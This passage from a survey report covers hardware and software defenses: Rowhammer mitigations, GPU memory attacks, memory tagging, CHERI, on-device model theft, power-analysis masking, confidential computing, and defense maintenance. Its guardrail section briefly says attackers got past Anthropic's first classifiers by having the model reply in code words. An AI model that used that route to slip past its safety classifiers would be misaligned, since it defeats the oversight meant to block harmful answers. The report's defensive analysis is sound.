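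The simulator had accounted for the steps that PRAC lengthens but not those it shortens. The slowdown was smaller still on real computers, partly because the data a program needs is often already in the cache or in an open row. The simulator had therefore greatly overestimated PRAC's slowdown, whereas earlier simulators had greatly underestimated the slowdown from the Spectre redesigns.

The lower figures have limits. Kim and colleagues changed the timings of ordinary memory, which has no counters, so they did not measure the pauses after an alert. They expect these pauses to be negligible for normal programs. Samsung partly funded the work, and two Samsung employees co-wrote it. *Loaded Dice* (2026) still cites an average overhead of about 10% and says it grows sharply with faster memory. The counters also take up chip area regardless of memory speed.

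Google, which helped develop the standard, wrote before May 2026 that current DDR5 systems lacked PRAC and that upcoming versions would support it. PRAC is optional in DDR5, so manufacturers can sell standard-compliant memory without it. *Loaded Dice* predicts wider use in DDR6, where PRAC may become mandatory.

Even with PRAC, customers will have to trust the manufacturer. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) explains that the standard leaves important choices open, such as how the chip chooses which rows to refresh first. A simple first-in, first-out queue is vulnerable to attack, while having no queue can severely slow the system. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues, 2026) adds that manufacturers choose the limit that triggers an alert and don't disclose it.

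### Microsoft's own controller

A company that designs its own processors doesn't have to wait for PRAC. Microsoft built a defense called Sigries into the memory controller of Cobalt 200, a chip for its Azure cloud servers. Sigries splits each bank into parts and gives each part a small tracker with a few dozen entries. Ordinary programs don't fill the tracker, so they run at full speed. If a program fills it, Sigries falls back to PARA, the defense published in 2014, for several minutes in that part of the memory.

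Microsoft published the design, which Taneja and Qureshi call the first production Rowhammer defense that a research paper has described in detail. They then found a flaw in how Sigries switches from PARA back to the tracker, a step Microsoft had considered safe. Both modes are safe if a row starts with a count of zero. But at the switch, a row may already have hundreds of openings that no refresh has canceled out, and the tracker restarts its count at zero.

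Microsoft's design appears to allow each part of the memory to be vulnerable for about one hour per year, but an attacker can also rotate among many parts. Taneja and Qureshi calculate that such an attack would succeed after about one second on average, compared with 13 years for PARA alone. Microsoft did not publish its settings, so the calculation uses estimates and may not hold for the actual servers. Taneja and Qureshi also propose a replacement that sets both modes together and needs less storage.

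Publishing the design let outsiders find a possible weakness within months, without the custom test boards that Phoenix required. Microsoft had combined two sound, published methods, and the combination was weaker than either one. This shows how much invention is still needed in what looks like an engineering job.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest detecting attacks on machines that lack good protection. Their prototype, HammerWatch, collects reports of memory errors and stores a tamper-resistant record of them in a security chip. Other computers can request the record and refuse to work with a machine that shows signs of an attack. HammerWatch doesn't protect the attacked machine, and its tests used simulated access patterns, but the part that relies on error reports could run on servers that companies already own.

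### Graphics memory

AI models mostly run on graphics processors, whose memory follows different standards. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that Rowhammer works on that memory too. The attack flipped only eight bits in the four memory banks tested on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

Flipping one bit in each of five image classifiers cut their accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits for the exponent, which sets the number's size. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

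The card already had a defense, error correction, which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the card can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. It was off by default because it takes up 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%. Nvidia recommended turning it on. Unlike PRAC, error correction needed no new chips, so for a while the main obstacles were the default setting and the loss of memory and speed.

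That lasted about a year, until Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found, in *GPUThor*, two reasons why earlier attacks had flipped so few bits. Graphics processors merge repeated requests for the same row, which kept much of the hammering from reaching the memory. GPUThor spreads its requests across different groups of threads, because the card doesn't merge requests from different groups. The memory also acts against suspicious rows, but only about once every 72 refresh intervals. GPUThor therefore hammers its targets hard for five intervals, mixing in some decoy rows, and uses only decoys in the sixth.

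| Attack | Graphics card | Flipped bits per gigabyte, without error correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | A6000 | 16 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor, 2026 | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor, 2026 | A5000 | 377,552 |

With so many flips, some land close enough together to defeat error correction. Two flips in the same 16 bytes cause an error that the card can detect but not repair. On an A6000 with error correction on, this happened about once an hour and shut the card down until someone reset it. Three flips can make the error correction change the wrong bit, which leaves bad data without any warning.

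The card also keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects a double error, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data during that time. Lin and colleagues used this delay to gain full control of a machine with error correction turned on. Faster error handling might fix this, but it wouldn't help with triple flips.

Error correction still makes the attack slower and more likely to be noticed, so it is worth using. But some customers can't turn it on. GPUThor's other three test cards were in the cloud, where the provider didn't give renters that option.

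### Memory tagging

Memory tagging uses new hardware to catch faults in software, whereas Rowhammer defenses have to prevent a fault in the hardware itself. Arm's version marks every 16 bytes of memory with a four-bit tag and puts a matching tag in the unused upper bits of the pointer. If a program writes past the end of one block into the next, the tags don't match and the processor stops it. When a program frees a block and the system reuses the memory, the block gets a new tag, so an old pointer no longer matches.

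A four-bit tag has only 16 possible values, so an attacker who guesses at random has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. A wrong guess crashes the program. An attack that needs two correct guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding. The protection works only if the tags stay secret, and Apple cites research showing that attackers can learn them on Google's Pixel phones through speculative execution, which Spectre also exploits.

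The Pixel 8 reached buyers four years after Arm published its memory tagging specification, with tagging available but switched off. Apple shipped tagging two years later, switched on. It had begun evaluating ways to build memory protection into its chips after 2018, and from 2020 to 2025 its own team of attackers tried to break the design, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips. This let Apple fix weaknesses that no later update could have fixed. For example, it designed the processor so that a tag's value can't affect speculative execution.

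Apple announced the result, Memory Integrity Enforcement, on September 9, 2025. Privacy Guides' *Memory Integrity Enforcement Changes the Game on iOS* (2025) observed that the company hardly advertised it at the product launch. The system combines tagging with memory allocators, the software that hands out blocks of memory. The allocators keep different types of data on separate 16-kilobyte pages, which stops many attacks without tags. Apple uses tags to protect the smaller blocks within each type, which the allocators can't protect by themselves.

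Controlling both the chip and the operating system mattered most here. Because Apple knew which blocks its software would tag, it could predict how many checks the processor would have to make and design the chip to handle them. It then used what it learned from the hardware to change the software and reduce the overhead further. Older iPhones can't check tags but still get the improved allocators. A company that buys its chips elsewhere would have to persuade the chip maker to devote the extra chip area before either of them knew how well the software would use it.

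Apple says it devoted an extraordinary amount of chip area, processor speed and memory to the protection but gives no figures. The tags use four bits for every 16 bytes, or about 3% of the memory they cover. Apple also reports that it could not rebuild any of the real attacks it tested, even after swapping in new bugs. The test was demanding, but Apple ran it on its own product. Calif, a security company, has since used AI to help build an attack that takes over a Mac despite the protection.

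A company that controls both the chip and the software may still not deploy a defense. Google develops Android and designs the Pixel's main chip around Arm processor cores, yet it left memory tagging off. GrapheneOS, which controls no hardware, turned it on. The Pixel 8 already had the necessary hardware, so deployment required only software work and a decision about how much slowdown and how many crashes to accept. Apple's stronger version of tagging required more invention and more money.

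### CHERI

CHERI, developed by the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. An ordinary 64-bit pointer holds only an address. A 128-bit capability also records where the block of memory the program may use begins and ends, and whether the program may read, write or run its contents. A separate hidden bit marks the capability as genuine. If a program overwrites any part of the capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the bit and the pointer stops working. A program can narrow a capability's limits but never widen them.

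For example, if a program gets a capability for a 100-byte block, using it to read byte 101 always fails, whereas memory tagging relies partly on chance. CHERI also avoids two of MPX's worst problems. It stores the limits with the address, so the processor needs no separate tables, and another thread can't change the address and limits separately. But the limits don't show whether the program has already freed the block, so software has to search memory for old capabilities and cancel them.

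Every program needs recompiling, and some need changes, usually because they treat pointers as ordinary numbers. In 2021, Robert Watson and colleagues reported adapting about 6 million lines of open-source desktop software by changing 0.026% of the lines, or roughly 1,600. That is encouraging, but it doesn't include the time it takes to find those lines. Companies would also have to recompile libraries from other suppliers, and some of those suppliers may no longer exist.

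The overhead depends on how many pointers a program stores. A list entry with an 8-byte number and an 8-byte pointer normally takes up 16 bytes. With CHERI it takes up 32, because CHERI's pointers take up 16 bytes and must start at an address that is a multiple of 16. Fewer entries then fit in the cache. A program that mostly processes images or sound would have little overhead, because most of its data isn't pointers.

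Arm built a prototype processor called Morello with support from the British government and began sending boards to researchers and companies in January 2022. Arm adapted an existing processor to save time, and this distorts speed tests. For instance, Morello can't predict jumps that change the limits on which code may run, so it stalls on them. The researchers had to create a special way of compiling benchmarks to work around the stalls. A commercial design could fix the problem, but someone would have to pay for it before knowing exactly how fast it would be.

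Arm never sold Morello as a product. In 2023 the processor company Codasip announced a CHERI design that chip makers could license. CHERI is more likely to be adopted first in small embedded chips than in phones or PCs, because one company often controls all the software on an embedded chip and can recompile it.

CHERI seems to fit the translation claim better than Rowhammer does. The basic design exists and the known software changes are small, but its benefits depend on chip makers and software companies each investing without waiting for the other.

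| Defense | First proposal | First product | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random refresh of neighboring rows (PARA) | 2014 (Mutlu) | Variants entering memory chips and controllers by 2019 (Mutlu) | Built into Microsoft's Cobalt 200 as a fallback by 2026 (Taneja and Qureshi) |
| Counter for every row (PRAC) | Considered and rejected in 2014; in the DDR5 standard since 2024 (Kim and colleagues) | None known in mid-2025 (Lin and colleagues) | Still optional in DDR5 in 2026 (*Loaded Dice*) |
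| Arm memory tagging | 2019 (Apple) | Pixel 8, October 2023 (Brand) | iPhone 17, September 2025, for the kernel and over 70 processes (Apple) |
| CHERI | Project began in 2010, first publications by 2012 (Cambridge and SRI) | Morello, 2022, a research prototype (Arm); licensable design announced in 2023 (Codasip) | No mass-market phone or PC |

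## Protecting AI models from theft on devices and accelerators

Memory tagging and Rowhammer defenses protect a machine's owner from outsiders. When a company ships an AI model inside an app, the attacker may be the phone's owner, who already has a copy of the model and can study it for as long as they like. A stolen model saves a competitor the cost of training one. It also makes other attacks easier, because the thief can test adversarial examples on a private copy until one works.

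### Four ways to copy a model

*SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to steal a model from a phone or other small device, each with its own kind of defense.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Usual defense | What the defense leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| App package | A copy of the app | Encrypting or disguising the model file | The model in memory, after the app has decrypted it |
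| Memory | Control of the phone while the model runs | A trusted execution environment | Data that passes between this environment and the rest of the chip |
| Side channels | Physical access, or a program running on the same chip | Masking, shuffling or shielding | The model's answers |
| Queries | Many chosen inputs and the model's answers | Detecting odd queries or altering the answers | Queries that look like ordinary use |

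A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor isolated so that other software on the machine can't read what runs in it. Most phones have one, called TrustZone on Arm processors, and use it for small jobs such as checking fingerprints.

A thief who fails with one method can try the next, but the work gets harder. A program can unpack thousands of apps in a row, whereas reading models from memory requires someone to get each app to run its model.

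A thief can copy a model without seeing it by sending it queries and training an imitation on its answers. Nayan and colleagues tested two defenses that alter the answers. One slightly shifts the model's confidence scores so that an imitation learns poorly from them, and the other gives wrong answers to inputs unlike those the model was made for. On standard test models, both reduced the protected model's accuracy by 1% or less. But a thief who sends natural-looking images can pass for an ordinary user, and an honest user with an unusual image may get a wrong answer. An online service can also limit how many queries each account makes, but on a phone the app would have to count them, and a thief who controls the phone could tamper with the count.

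### Encryption that many apps lack

To find out how many models have any protection, Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 onward. The apps contained about 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were unique. An existing tool recovered 48.81% of all models, and 33.83% of the unique ones, in a form that anyone could read. The share of models it could recover this way rose over the four years, even though more defenses had become available.

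The two percentages differ because app developers reuse models, and they reuse unprotected ones more. The figures imply that each unprotected model appeared about eight times on average, and each protected one about four times. Some of the most widely copied models are probably free ones that nobody needs to hide, so the share of valuable models left unprotected may be lower than a third.

Encrypting the file takes little time and energy. On a Pixel 6 phone, encrypting a 1 MB file took 0.05 seconds and decrypting it took 0.02 seconds. The developer can encrypt the file before releasing the app, so users wait only for decryption. In a test on a desktop computer, encryption raised the energy used from 0.41 to 3.28 joules, while the two defenses that alter answers each used about 30 joules. For comparison, a phone battery holds around 60,000 joules.

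Nayan and colleagues suggest two reasons developers still don't encrypt their models. Most of the tools are tied to one company's products, such as Samsung's Knox. The few from researchers focus on TensorFlow, a framework for building models, but only about 7% of the models in the collection were purely TensorFlow. Someone also has to manage the keys. An earlier study found apps that shipped the key in the same package as the encrypted model, where a thief could find both.

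These explanations are guesses, since nobody asked the developers, and some may not care whether anyone copies their model. For those who do, encryption is a good example of a workable defense going unused. The method is decades old and needs no further invention. Developers need encryption support that covers every common model format, preferably from the maker of the operating system. Apple already offers encryption for models in its own Core ML format.

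Encryption is weak in theory because the app has to decrypt the model to use it. The tool ModelXtractor has copied models from memory even when their developers had encrypted them three times. In practice, copying many models this way is hard. Nayan and colleagues found 27 unique encrypted models in formats the tool could handle, tried it on ten of them, and got no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the tool or never started the model, while others required a phone number from a particular country or an account at a local bank. These obstacles might not stop a competitor who wants one particular model, but they do stop someone from collecting thousands of models.

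### Running the model in isolation

A trusted execution environment keeps the decrypted model out of reach of the rest of the phone. But it usually has little memory and often can't use the phone's graphics processor, so a large model may not fit or may run very slowly. Many designs therefore run only the most sensitive parts of the model inside the environment and the rest outside.

ShadowNet is one of these designs. Most of a neural network's work is multiplying inputs by weights, which graphics processors do quickly. ShadowNet disguises the weights with a mathematical transformation and sends this work to the graphics processor. The trusted environment then reverses the transformation and carries out the remaining steps itself. For each model, a developer has to:

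1. prepare the model with a particular programming interface, called Keras;
2. choose a scheme for disguising the weights;
3. split the model according to a set of rules;
4. generate the weights for the part that runs in the trusted environment;
5. write two programs with ShadowNet's libraries, one for each side of the split.

Nayan and colleagues reproduced ShadowNet's results on the models from its own paper in a simulated trusted environment, but could not test it on the models they collected from real apps. ShadowNet's prototype was built for one development board and may not work on other hardware.

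They also had two graduate students check whether other published defenses still worked, with up to a week for each. All seven defenses for model files worked, and six came from companies or industry projects that maintain them. Of the 13 defenses for memory and side channels, seven had public code and only five reproduced the published results. Developers could therefore get working tools for the route that is easiest to block, but for the harder ones they would often have had to build the defense from a paper.

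Newer designs have made isolation much faster. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes TZ-LLM, which runs an entire language model in TrustZone and gives it safe access to the phone's AI accelerator. The first word of an answer takes 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear, and the rest takes 1.3% to 4.9% longer. Another design, TensorShield, protects only the most revealing parts of a model and runs up to 25 times as fast as earlier designs. It must first measure each type of hardware, which takes 23 to 85 minutes.

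Even so, Huang and colleagues conclude that phones still lack a widely adopted system that lets developers run a model in a trusted environment without doing this work themselves. Such a system would have to support many model formats, several kinds of processor, and each chip maker's isolation features.

Researchers have already proposed plenty of defenses against model theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found 27 that propose defenses against the theft or misuse of models. It found none that propose defenses against adversarial examples, although about a third of the attack papers concern them. The translation claim holds up fairly well for isolation on phones, because some designs have tolerable overhead but lack a platform that only chip makers and operating-system developers can supply.

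### Disguises that thieves can see through

Developers who want something easier than a trusted environment can obfuscate the model, rearranging and renaming its parts so that it still works but is hard to read. The tool ModelObfuscator does this with only about 1% extra delay, but it uses about 20% more memory. Later work showed that an attacker could recover 98.76% of the weights by watching the model run. The next version, DynaMO, reduced this to 52.52% and used 28.1% more memory. A thief who gets half the weights may not have a working copy, but still has much of what the company wanted to hide.

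All obfuscation has this weakness, because the disguised parts must produce the right answers when the phone puts them together. Splitting a model and disguising the exposed part can fail for a similar reason. Companies often build a private language model by adjusting a public one, which leaves most of the weights close to the originals. The ArrowMatch attack compares the disguised weights with the public ones and uses the resemblance to undo the disguise. The same researchers designed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, but removing it inside the trusted environment takes about 41% of the running time.

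A company can also watermark its model by adjusting some weights so that certain inputs produce answers only that model would give. The watermark can help the company prove that a rival's model is a copy, but it doesn't prevent theft. Huang and colleagues report that THEMIS, a watermarking tool, worked on the models in 327 of 403 apps from Google's app store. Without labeled data to guide the changes, THEMIS could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 12.76%. A thief can weaken the watermark by converting the model to another format or changing how an app presents its answers.

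### How masking works

A chip's power use varies with the numbers it processes, even with encryption and isolation in place. An attacker who can measure power use over many runs can use statistics to work out the model's weights. Masking, which engineers developed to protect encryption keys, makes the measurements much less useful.

Masking splits each secret value into random shares. To hide the number 200, for example, the chip picks a new random number r for each run and works separately with r and 200 − r. Neither share alone should reveal anything about 200, so neither should the power the chip uses to process that share. The chip combines the results only at the end.

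In most ciphers, subtracting a random number r hides a value because the numbers wrap around. If every number has to be between 0 and 255, 200 − r goes back to 255 when it falls below 0, and every result is equally likely. Neural networks use ordinary arithmetic, where a result can be negative. If r is a random number from 0 to 255, 200 − r is negative about 21% of the time, and 50 − r is negative about 80% of the time. An attacker who can detect the sign therefore learns something about the hidden number.

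Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) identified this leak in *MaskedNet* when they adapted masking to a neural network. They also found other difficulties. A network can add up weighted inputs on each share separately, but it usually then has to check whether the total is positive. The chip must do this without adding the two shares together, because that would expose the total. Ciphers also have steps that are hard to mask, but a neural network is usually much larger. A device can replace its encryption key regularly, which limits how many measurements an attacker can collect for any one key, but a model's weights stay the same until the company releases a new version.

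The work also grows quickly with the number of shares. Multiplying two values that each have two shares takes four smaller multiplications, and with three shares it takes nine. Designers may still need more than two shares, because a second-order attack, which combines measurements of two shares, can defeat a design that uses only two.

### What masking costs

MaskedNet masks most of the network but protects the sign with balanced circuits, which try to keep power use constant. In *BoMaNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) then masked the whole computation by breaking it down into simple logic operations. They tested both designs on reconfigurable chips running small networks that recognize handwritten digits.

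| | MaskedNet | BoMaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Logic elements, unprotected | 39,029 | 2,958 |
| Logic elements, masked | 88,798 (2.3 times) | 17,457 (5.9 times) |
| Clock cycles per image, unprotected | 3,192 | 2.85 million |
| Clock cycles per image, masked | 7,248 (2.3 times) | 2.94 million (1.03 times) |

BoMaNet increases latency by only 3.5%, but that is relative to an unprotected version that was already very slow because it did one addition at a time to save space. At the 24 MHz clock speed used in both tests, the masked MaskedNet classifies an image in about 0.3 milliseconds, while BoMaNet takes about 122. Chip area multiplied by time is a fairer measure, and it is about 80 times as high for BoMaNet as for MaskedNet.

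BoMaNet's protection is also much stronger. Without masking, an attack on the MaskedNet hardware needed 200 measurements. With masking, the simplest attack failed with 100,000, but a second-order attack succeeded with about 3,700. The balanced circuits for the sign leaked detectably after 40,000. BoMaNet showed no leak of its weights in 2 million measurements, which took a week to collect and filled 28 terabytes. These were low-noise laboratory tests, and an attacker in the field would need more measurements.

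In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021), a faster adding circuit reduced the protected design's combined area and delay from 5.4 times that of an unprotected chip to 4.7 times. Processing the neurons in a random order protected the design against a second-order attack for at least 3 million measurements. A different circuit cut the combined area and delay by a further half but began to leak after 270,000 measurements.

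These comparisons don't include energy, which matters most in battery-powered devices. In 2022, Maji and colleagues at MIT presented a masked AI chip that took up about 1.6 times the area and used about 5.5 times the power of an unprotected one. Engineers have since reduced the overhead of masking, but it is still far above the 10% that Szekeres and colleagues suggested as a rough limit for software defenses.

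### How practical the attacks are

Whether masking is worth this much depends on how likely someone is to steal a model by measuring a chip. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) compared 27 published attacks of this kind in *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*. They take the threat seriously, and give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal its model.

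The attacks rely on favorable conditions. The attacker has to get close to a device that has no countermeasures, and may also need an identical device to practice on. The attacker also has to know the network's architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect, before recovering the weights. All 27 attacks targeted fairly simple kinds of network, and none targeted a transformer, the kind used in today's language models.

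In their own experiments on a commercial Xilinx AI accelerator, Horváth and colleagues found that an attacker can sometimes work out a model's architecture with less prior knowledge than earlier papers had assumed, but must then choose among more candidates. Their simulations showed that recovering the weights of deep networks is inefficient because mistakes in one layer carry over to the next. Even an attack that gets each weight right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of recovering 100 weights in a row.

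They also found a way to learn some features of the input without knowing anything about the network. For a medical device, this may be the more serious risk, because the input could be a patient's scan.

Balanced circuits, masking and shielding can make these attacks harder, but few companies have much reason to pay for them. A thief who wants a model from a phone app will usually try the app's package first, and about a third of the unique models in the Android study had no protection there. Masking makes more sense for military equipment or other devices that hold a very valuable model and might fall into an attacker's hands. Leaving masking out of an ordinary app is probably a sound decision, so it is little evidence that useful research is failing to reach deployment.

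### A cheaper countermeasure that failed

Researchers have looked for ways to hide a model's power use with less overhead. MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2025, is based on a technique for making networks faster. It divides an image's pixels into important and unimportant ones, then randomly skips some of the unimportant ones in each run. This keeps an attacker from telling which weight the chip is using at a given moment, so an attack should need exponentially more measurements. The answers stay accurate because the chip never skips an important pixel.

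*Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) showed that that last rule was the weakness, because important, skipped and unskipped pixels leave visibly different patterns in the power measurements. An attacker can use these patterns to pick out the important pixels and then attack the weights as if the chip had no protection.

Casalino and colleagues tested the new attack on a small network running on a microcontroller. With 50,000 measurements, an ordinary attack recovered 3 of the 25 important weights targeted. The new attack recovered 24, and the one it missed had also resisted an attack on the unprotected network. The defense's original code was not public, so they wrote their own version from the published description, and details of it may have made the patterns clearer. But they argue that better code wouldn't solve the problem, because the chip never skips important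 pixels and an attacker who compares enough runs can identify them by elimination.

MACPruning failed against an adaptive attack because its original security analysis did not cover attackers who look for these patterns. A company that adopted it in 2025 for its low overhead would have shipped a defense that researchers broke within about a year. Researchers still need to invent a practical defense against power measurements, because the strong designs add too much overhead for most devices and MACPruning did not work.

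### Confidential computing on graphics processors

The most valuable models run in data centers, often on rented machines. Confidential computing extends a trusted execution environment to these machines, so a customer can use them without trusting the cloud company's software or staff. Nayan and colleagues trace the idea of confidential computing on graphics processors to Graviton, a research design that required changes to the hardware. In 2022, Nvidia announced the H100, its first data-center graphics processor with a confidential mode.

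The customer's program runs in an isolated virtual machine on the main processor. Everything it sends to the graphics processor is encrypted in transit and decrypted there. Before sending a model, the customer can ask for an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that the protection is on.

The overhead depends mostly on how much data moves between the two processors. In 2024, Zhu, Yin and colleagues at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, measured an overhead below 7% on the H100 for most typical requests to language models. It was close to zero for large models and long texts, where the graphics processor spends most of its time calculating. The overhead is much larger when a model doesn't fit in the graphics processor's memory and the system has to keep moving data in and out. In *PipeLLM* (2024), Tan and colleagues measured throughput losses of 52.8% with a model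 of 30 billion parameters and 88.2% with one of 66 billion. They built a system that predicts which data the model will need and encrypts it in advance, which brought the loss below 20%.

Microsoft has rented out confidential H100 machines through its Azure cloud service since 2024. Customers get the protection only if they choose a machine that supports it. Compared with masking, this idea moved successfully from research into practice. It became a supported product within a few years, and its overhead for common uses is below the 10% that often puts companies off.

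However, this protection doesn't stop everyone with physical access to the machine. *TEE.fail*, published by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in October 2025, describes an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the data passing between a server's main processor and its memory. The data is encrypted, but the same value at the same address always looks the same in encrypted form. The researchers used these repetitions to recover the secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker could convince a customer that an unprotected machine was protected. This also undermined the guarantee for Nvidia's graphics processors. On AMD machines, the researchers recovered signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key.

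Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks of this kind from their threat models. This exclusion is reasonable if the customer is worried about hackers or other customers, who can't get into the data center. But the cloud company can get in, and confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust it.

The first version of Intel's trusted execution environment already had a stronger form of memory encryption. It used counters to make the same value look different each time it was encrypted, but it could protect only about 128 MB of memory. Intel dropped the counters in later versions to cover the far larger memory of a server.

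## Keeping a defense working after release

Defenses can weaken after release, as Intel's memory encryption did when the company adapted it to larger servers. Maintaining a defense means keeping it effective as software, hardware, AI models and attackers change.

Maintenance can easily take more work than building the defense. Suppose a team spends 20 engineer-weeks building a defense for a program that has eight releases a year. If adapting and retesting the defense takes 2 engineer-weeks per release, the maintenance over five years comes to:

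2 × 8 × 5 = 80 engineer-weeks

Maintaining a defense takes more work than building it after ten releases, or 15 months. A tool that halved the maintenance would save 40 weeks, compared with 10 for one that halved the work of building the defense. An academic prototype covers at most the first 20 weeks of work, and even a finished product can disappear if maintenance stops, as Intel MPX did.

Developers can prevent some maintenance work at the start. halvarflake advises them to review a defense's code very strictly, especially in the kernel, and to question any complexity it doesn't need. Anyone who later changes the program has to understand that complexity first.

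### Assumptions that stop holding

A defense can fail even if nobody changes it, because it relies on assumptions about the rest of the system. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026), in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, call this weakness fragility. They test for it with a graph of memory attacks, in which each point is something an attacker can do and each line is an action that leads from one ability to another:

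1. They mark the lines that a defense blocks, along with any that its designers assume something else blocks.
2. Their software starts with an attacker who can only supply input to a program that uses memory normally, and follows every open line.
3. If the software reaches an attacker's goal, such as leaking data or running any code the attacker likes, they count the design as fragile.

They mapped 40 defenses this way, and the graph reproduced several known failures. SoftBound, for example, checks that pointers stay within their blocks of memory, and its faster mode checks only writes. In that mode, a program can still read from the wrong place, load an attacker's data and use it as an address, though researchers had assumed that checking writes was enough to prevent memory corruption. The software found the routes behind all four published attacks on this mode.

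The graph also shows how a safer programming language can make a program less secure. Rust prevents most memory errors, and developers often rewrite a C or C++ program in Rust one part at a time. Suppose they use control-flow integrity in the C part but leave it out of the Rust part, because safe Rust code can't corrupt the addresses that this defense checks. An attacker can still use a bug in the C part to overwrite an address that the Rust part later jumps to, and so take control of the program. Control-flow integrity would check that jump if the Rust part were still in C. Other researchers had already demonstrated this attack, and Rust's compiler developers have acknowledged that Rust code needs control-flow integrity too.

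Jacobs and colleagues then looked for defenses that would make the C part safe to combine with Rust. From 14 candidates, they found 55 minimal combinations that block every attack in the graph on C code alone, but only 4 of these kept the program safe when the C code was combined with Rust. Those 4 stop pointers from becoming invalid. The others catch an invalid pointer only when the C code uses it, which is too late if the Rust code uses it first.

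Moving a defense to a different processor can also break it. Control-flow integrity relies on the operating system to make code read-only and to stop the processor from running data as code. Current graphics processors lack these protections, so an attacker can overwrite the code without redirecting any jump. In the analysis, every defense against control-flow hijacking became fragile on graphics processors, while defenses that prevent the initial memory error did not.

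An open route in the graph shows only that an attack might be possible, and the Rust analysis assumes that nothing separates the two parts of the program. The graph also treats each blocked line as fully blocked, so a defense can pass the test and still fail in practice. The graph's main advantage is that the software can retest a defense automatically once someone has entered it. A team could run the test before adopting a new language or processor, instead of waiting for an attacker to find a gap.

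### Policies that operators switch off

Some defenses need regular adjustment by their operators. SELinux, a security feature of Linux, limits which files and network connections each program may use, so that an attacker who takes over one program can't reach everything else. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) states that the policies shipped with most versions of Linux are either too permissive or too complex to adapt. Operators often disable or bypass them instead of tuning them.

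For example, a company might move its website's files to a new disk that the SELinux policy doesn't cover. The web server can't read them, and the site goes down. The operator can work out which rule is missing, or switch SELinux to a mode that records violations without blocking them. The switch takes one command and brings the site back immediately, but it lifts SELinux's limits on every other program on the machine. An inventory of security features would still list SELinux as installed.

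Rules written for one system rarely fit another, so operators can't simply share the work of writing them. Ciocarlie and colleagues give no figures for how often operators switch these policies off, so it is hard to tell how much protection is lost this way.

### Retraining guardrails

Guardrails for AI models need maintenance when attackers find new ways to phrase their requests, and retraining on more examples isn't always enough. Attackers could get answers past Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers by having the model reply in code words, because one classifier checked the answers without the prompt that defined those words. More training examples would not have fully fixed this. Anthropic redesigned the system within a year.

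A new model can also make a guardrail out of date. Anthropic's and Google's probes use less computing per request than a separate classifier, but they read a model's activations, which mean different things in different models. Each new model therefore needs a new probe, so a company that has three models and replaces each twice a year has to train and test six probes a year. A separate classifier reads ordinary text and can stay in place when the model changes, although the company still has to check that it works on the new model's answers.

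Retraining can change the false-positive rate too. A classifier that learns to catch forbidden questions hidden in code may start refusing ordinary programming requests. The company then has to measure refusals on real traffic again, as Anthropic did with its shadow deployment, before it can safely turn on the new version.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Security software has bugs too, and AI models have become very good at finding them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) lists flaws in OpenSSL and wolfSSL, which encrypt network connections, and in the virus scanner ClamAV. A critical flaw in wolfSSL let an attacker forge the certificates that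 websites use to prove their identity.

According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the security company VulnCheck counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws. It found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The rest were 193 flaws not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn.

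The figure of 217 understates the number of fixes. On the same date, November 2, Anthropic's dashboard counted 629 patched flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the two sources and found that only 217 of the 629 were marked "fixed" in the ledger. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the ledger reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure window, the time maintainers get to fix it before publication, closes. Many patched flaws therefore probably still appear in the ledger as reported rather than fixed.

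The dashboard's earlier figures, which Openwall (2026) preserved in a mailing-list message, show how the backlog has grown:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of unpatched ones tripled. Between the two dates, there were more than six new reports for every new patch. The counts are not quite comparable, because in November Anthropic stopped counting many reports it had found to be duplicates.

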